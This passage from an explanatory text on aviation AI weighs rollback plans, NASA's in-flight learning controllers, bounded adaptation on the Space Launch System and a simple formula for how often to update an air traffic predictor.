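Rollback means returning to the earlier version. The provider should decide in advance what will trigger it, such as a certain rate of missed conflicts, and who can order it. The provider also has to keep the old input processing and procedures, because the old model may not work with the new ones. As with any withdrawal of authority, traffic must be low enough for the earlier arrangement to handle.

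Rolling back an update also restores the problem it was meant to solve. If the old model performs poorly with a new aircraft type, the provider could widen the safety margins for that type, or switch off the predictor for those flights and use a conventional formula. It should prepare this fallback before releasing the update.

### NASA's experiments with learning flight controls

The strongest argument for letting an AI system learn in service is that it could adapt to a damaged aircraft. If part of the tail jams in flight, the aircraft immediately responds differently to the controls. The crew may have only a few minutes, which is too little time for a company to collect data, retrain a model and obtain approval.

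In the mid-2000s, NASA tested a possible solution on a heavily modified F-15 fighter. A conventional controller calculated how to move the control surfaces. A neural network compared the response the pilot wanted with the aircraft's actual response, and changed its weights during the flight to correct the difference. The test team simulated a jammed stabilator, one of the two movable horizontal surfaces at the tail. With one stuck, trying to raise the nose also makes the aircraft roll.

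In 2007, John Bosworth and Peggy Williams-Hayes of NASA reported that adaptation generally improved the aircraft's pitch response in formation-flying tests. But it also produced a tendency towards pilot-induced oscillation in roll, in which the pilot's corrections fall out of step with the aircraft's motion and make the oscillation worse. A pilot in a damaged aircraft is also learning how it now responds, which is harder if the controls keep changing.

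NASA's flights showed that a network could learn quickly enough to help control a real aircraft. They also showed why tests without a pilot would be inadequate. The flights used a research aircraft with test pilots and conventional controls to fall back on, so they are not evidence that such a system would meet the requirements for an airliner.

An X-15 accident in November 1967 gives more reason for caution. The rocket plane, which had a self-adjusting control system, entered a spin at very high altitude. The pilot, Michael Adams, recovered from the spin, but the control system then sustained a violent pitching oscillation and failed to adjust itself to stop it. The aircraft broke up and Adams died. The system was far simpler than a neural network and adjusted only its gain, which is how strongly the controls responded to an error.

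Later NASA work moved towards simpler adaptation with tighter limits. In flights on a modified F/A-18 around 2010 and 2011, Curtis Hanson and colleagues compared three adaptive controllers of increasing complexity. The simplest adjusted only one number for pitch and one for roll, which engineers can analyse far more thoroughly than a network with many changing weights.

NASA then developed an adaptive controller for the Space Launch System, its heavy rocket. The controller multiplies the normal steering commands by a single number, which rises if the rocket strays from its intended attitude and falls if the controller detects a dangerous oscillation. Fixed limits keep this number between about half and twice its design value. NASA tested the method on the F/A-18 in 2013 and included it on the rocket's first flight, Artemis I, in November 2022.

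Engineers can check that the rocket remains stable at both limits and at values in between. They also have to show that it remains stable when the value changes rapidly, since a system can be stable at every fixed setting and still become unstable while the setting changes. This work is demanding but has a definite scope, because the number can't leave its range and doesn't depend on earlier launches.

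Bounded adaptation keeps much of the safety case that unrestricted learning would lose, but it can correct only the kinds of problem its designers anticipated. For example, adjusting a single multiplier can make a rocket respond more strongly or weakly, but it can't give it a new way to steer.

### How often to update

Refusing all updates would make a safety case easier to maintain, but the model could become steadily less accurate while its documentation remained in order. EASA warns that an AI system whose learning database is not updated may lead its user to make mistakes. Updating too often is also risky, because any new version may contain a fault that the tests missed.

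A simple calculation shows the balance. Suppose drift adds *g* serious errors a month for every month since the last update, and each update introduces *r* serious errors on average before the provider finds and corrects them. If the provider updates every *T* months, the average number of extra errors per month is

*gT*/2 + *r*/*T*

which is lowest when *T* = √(2*r*/*g*). If *g* is 2 and *r* is 9, the best interval is three months.

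| Time between updates | Extra errors a month from drift | Extra errors a month from updates | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 month | 1 | 9 | 10 |
| 3 months | 3 | 3 | 6 |
| 12 months | 12 | 0.75 | 12.75 |

These figures are invented, and real drift tends to come in jumps, such as when a new aircraft type arrives. The formula still shows why better testing helps. If the provider could reduce *r* from 9 to 1, the best interval would fall to one month and the total to 2 errors a month. The FAA also says that the need to assure each update limits how often a developer can release one. It wants assurance methods that are sufficient for a revision and proportionate to it, so that assurance does not delay useful corrections.

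For most air traffic tools, conditions change over weeks or months, which leaves time to test a new version offline. The case for learning in service is strongest in emergencies like the jammed tail, when the old model is suddenly wrong and nobody can replace it in time. Even then, the designer could limit what the system may change, let it adapt only after it detects damage, and have it discard what it learned once the aircraft has landed. A climb predictor has no comparable emergency. If a new aircraft type arrives before the next version is ready, the provider can exclude that type from the predictor's domain and give those aircraft more room.
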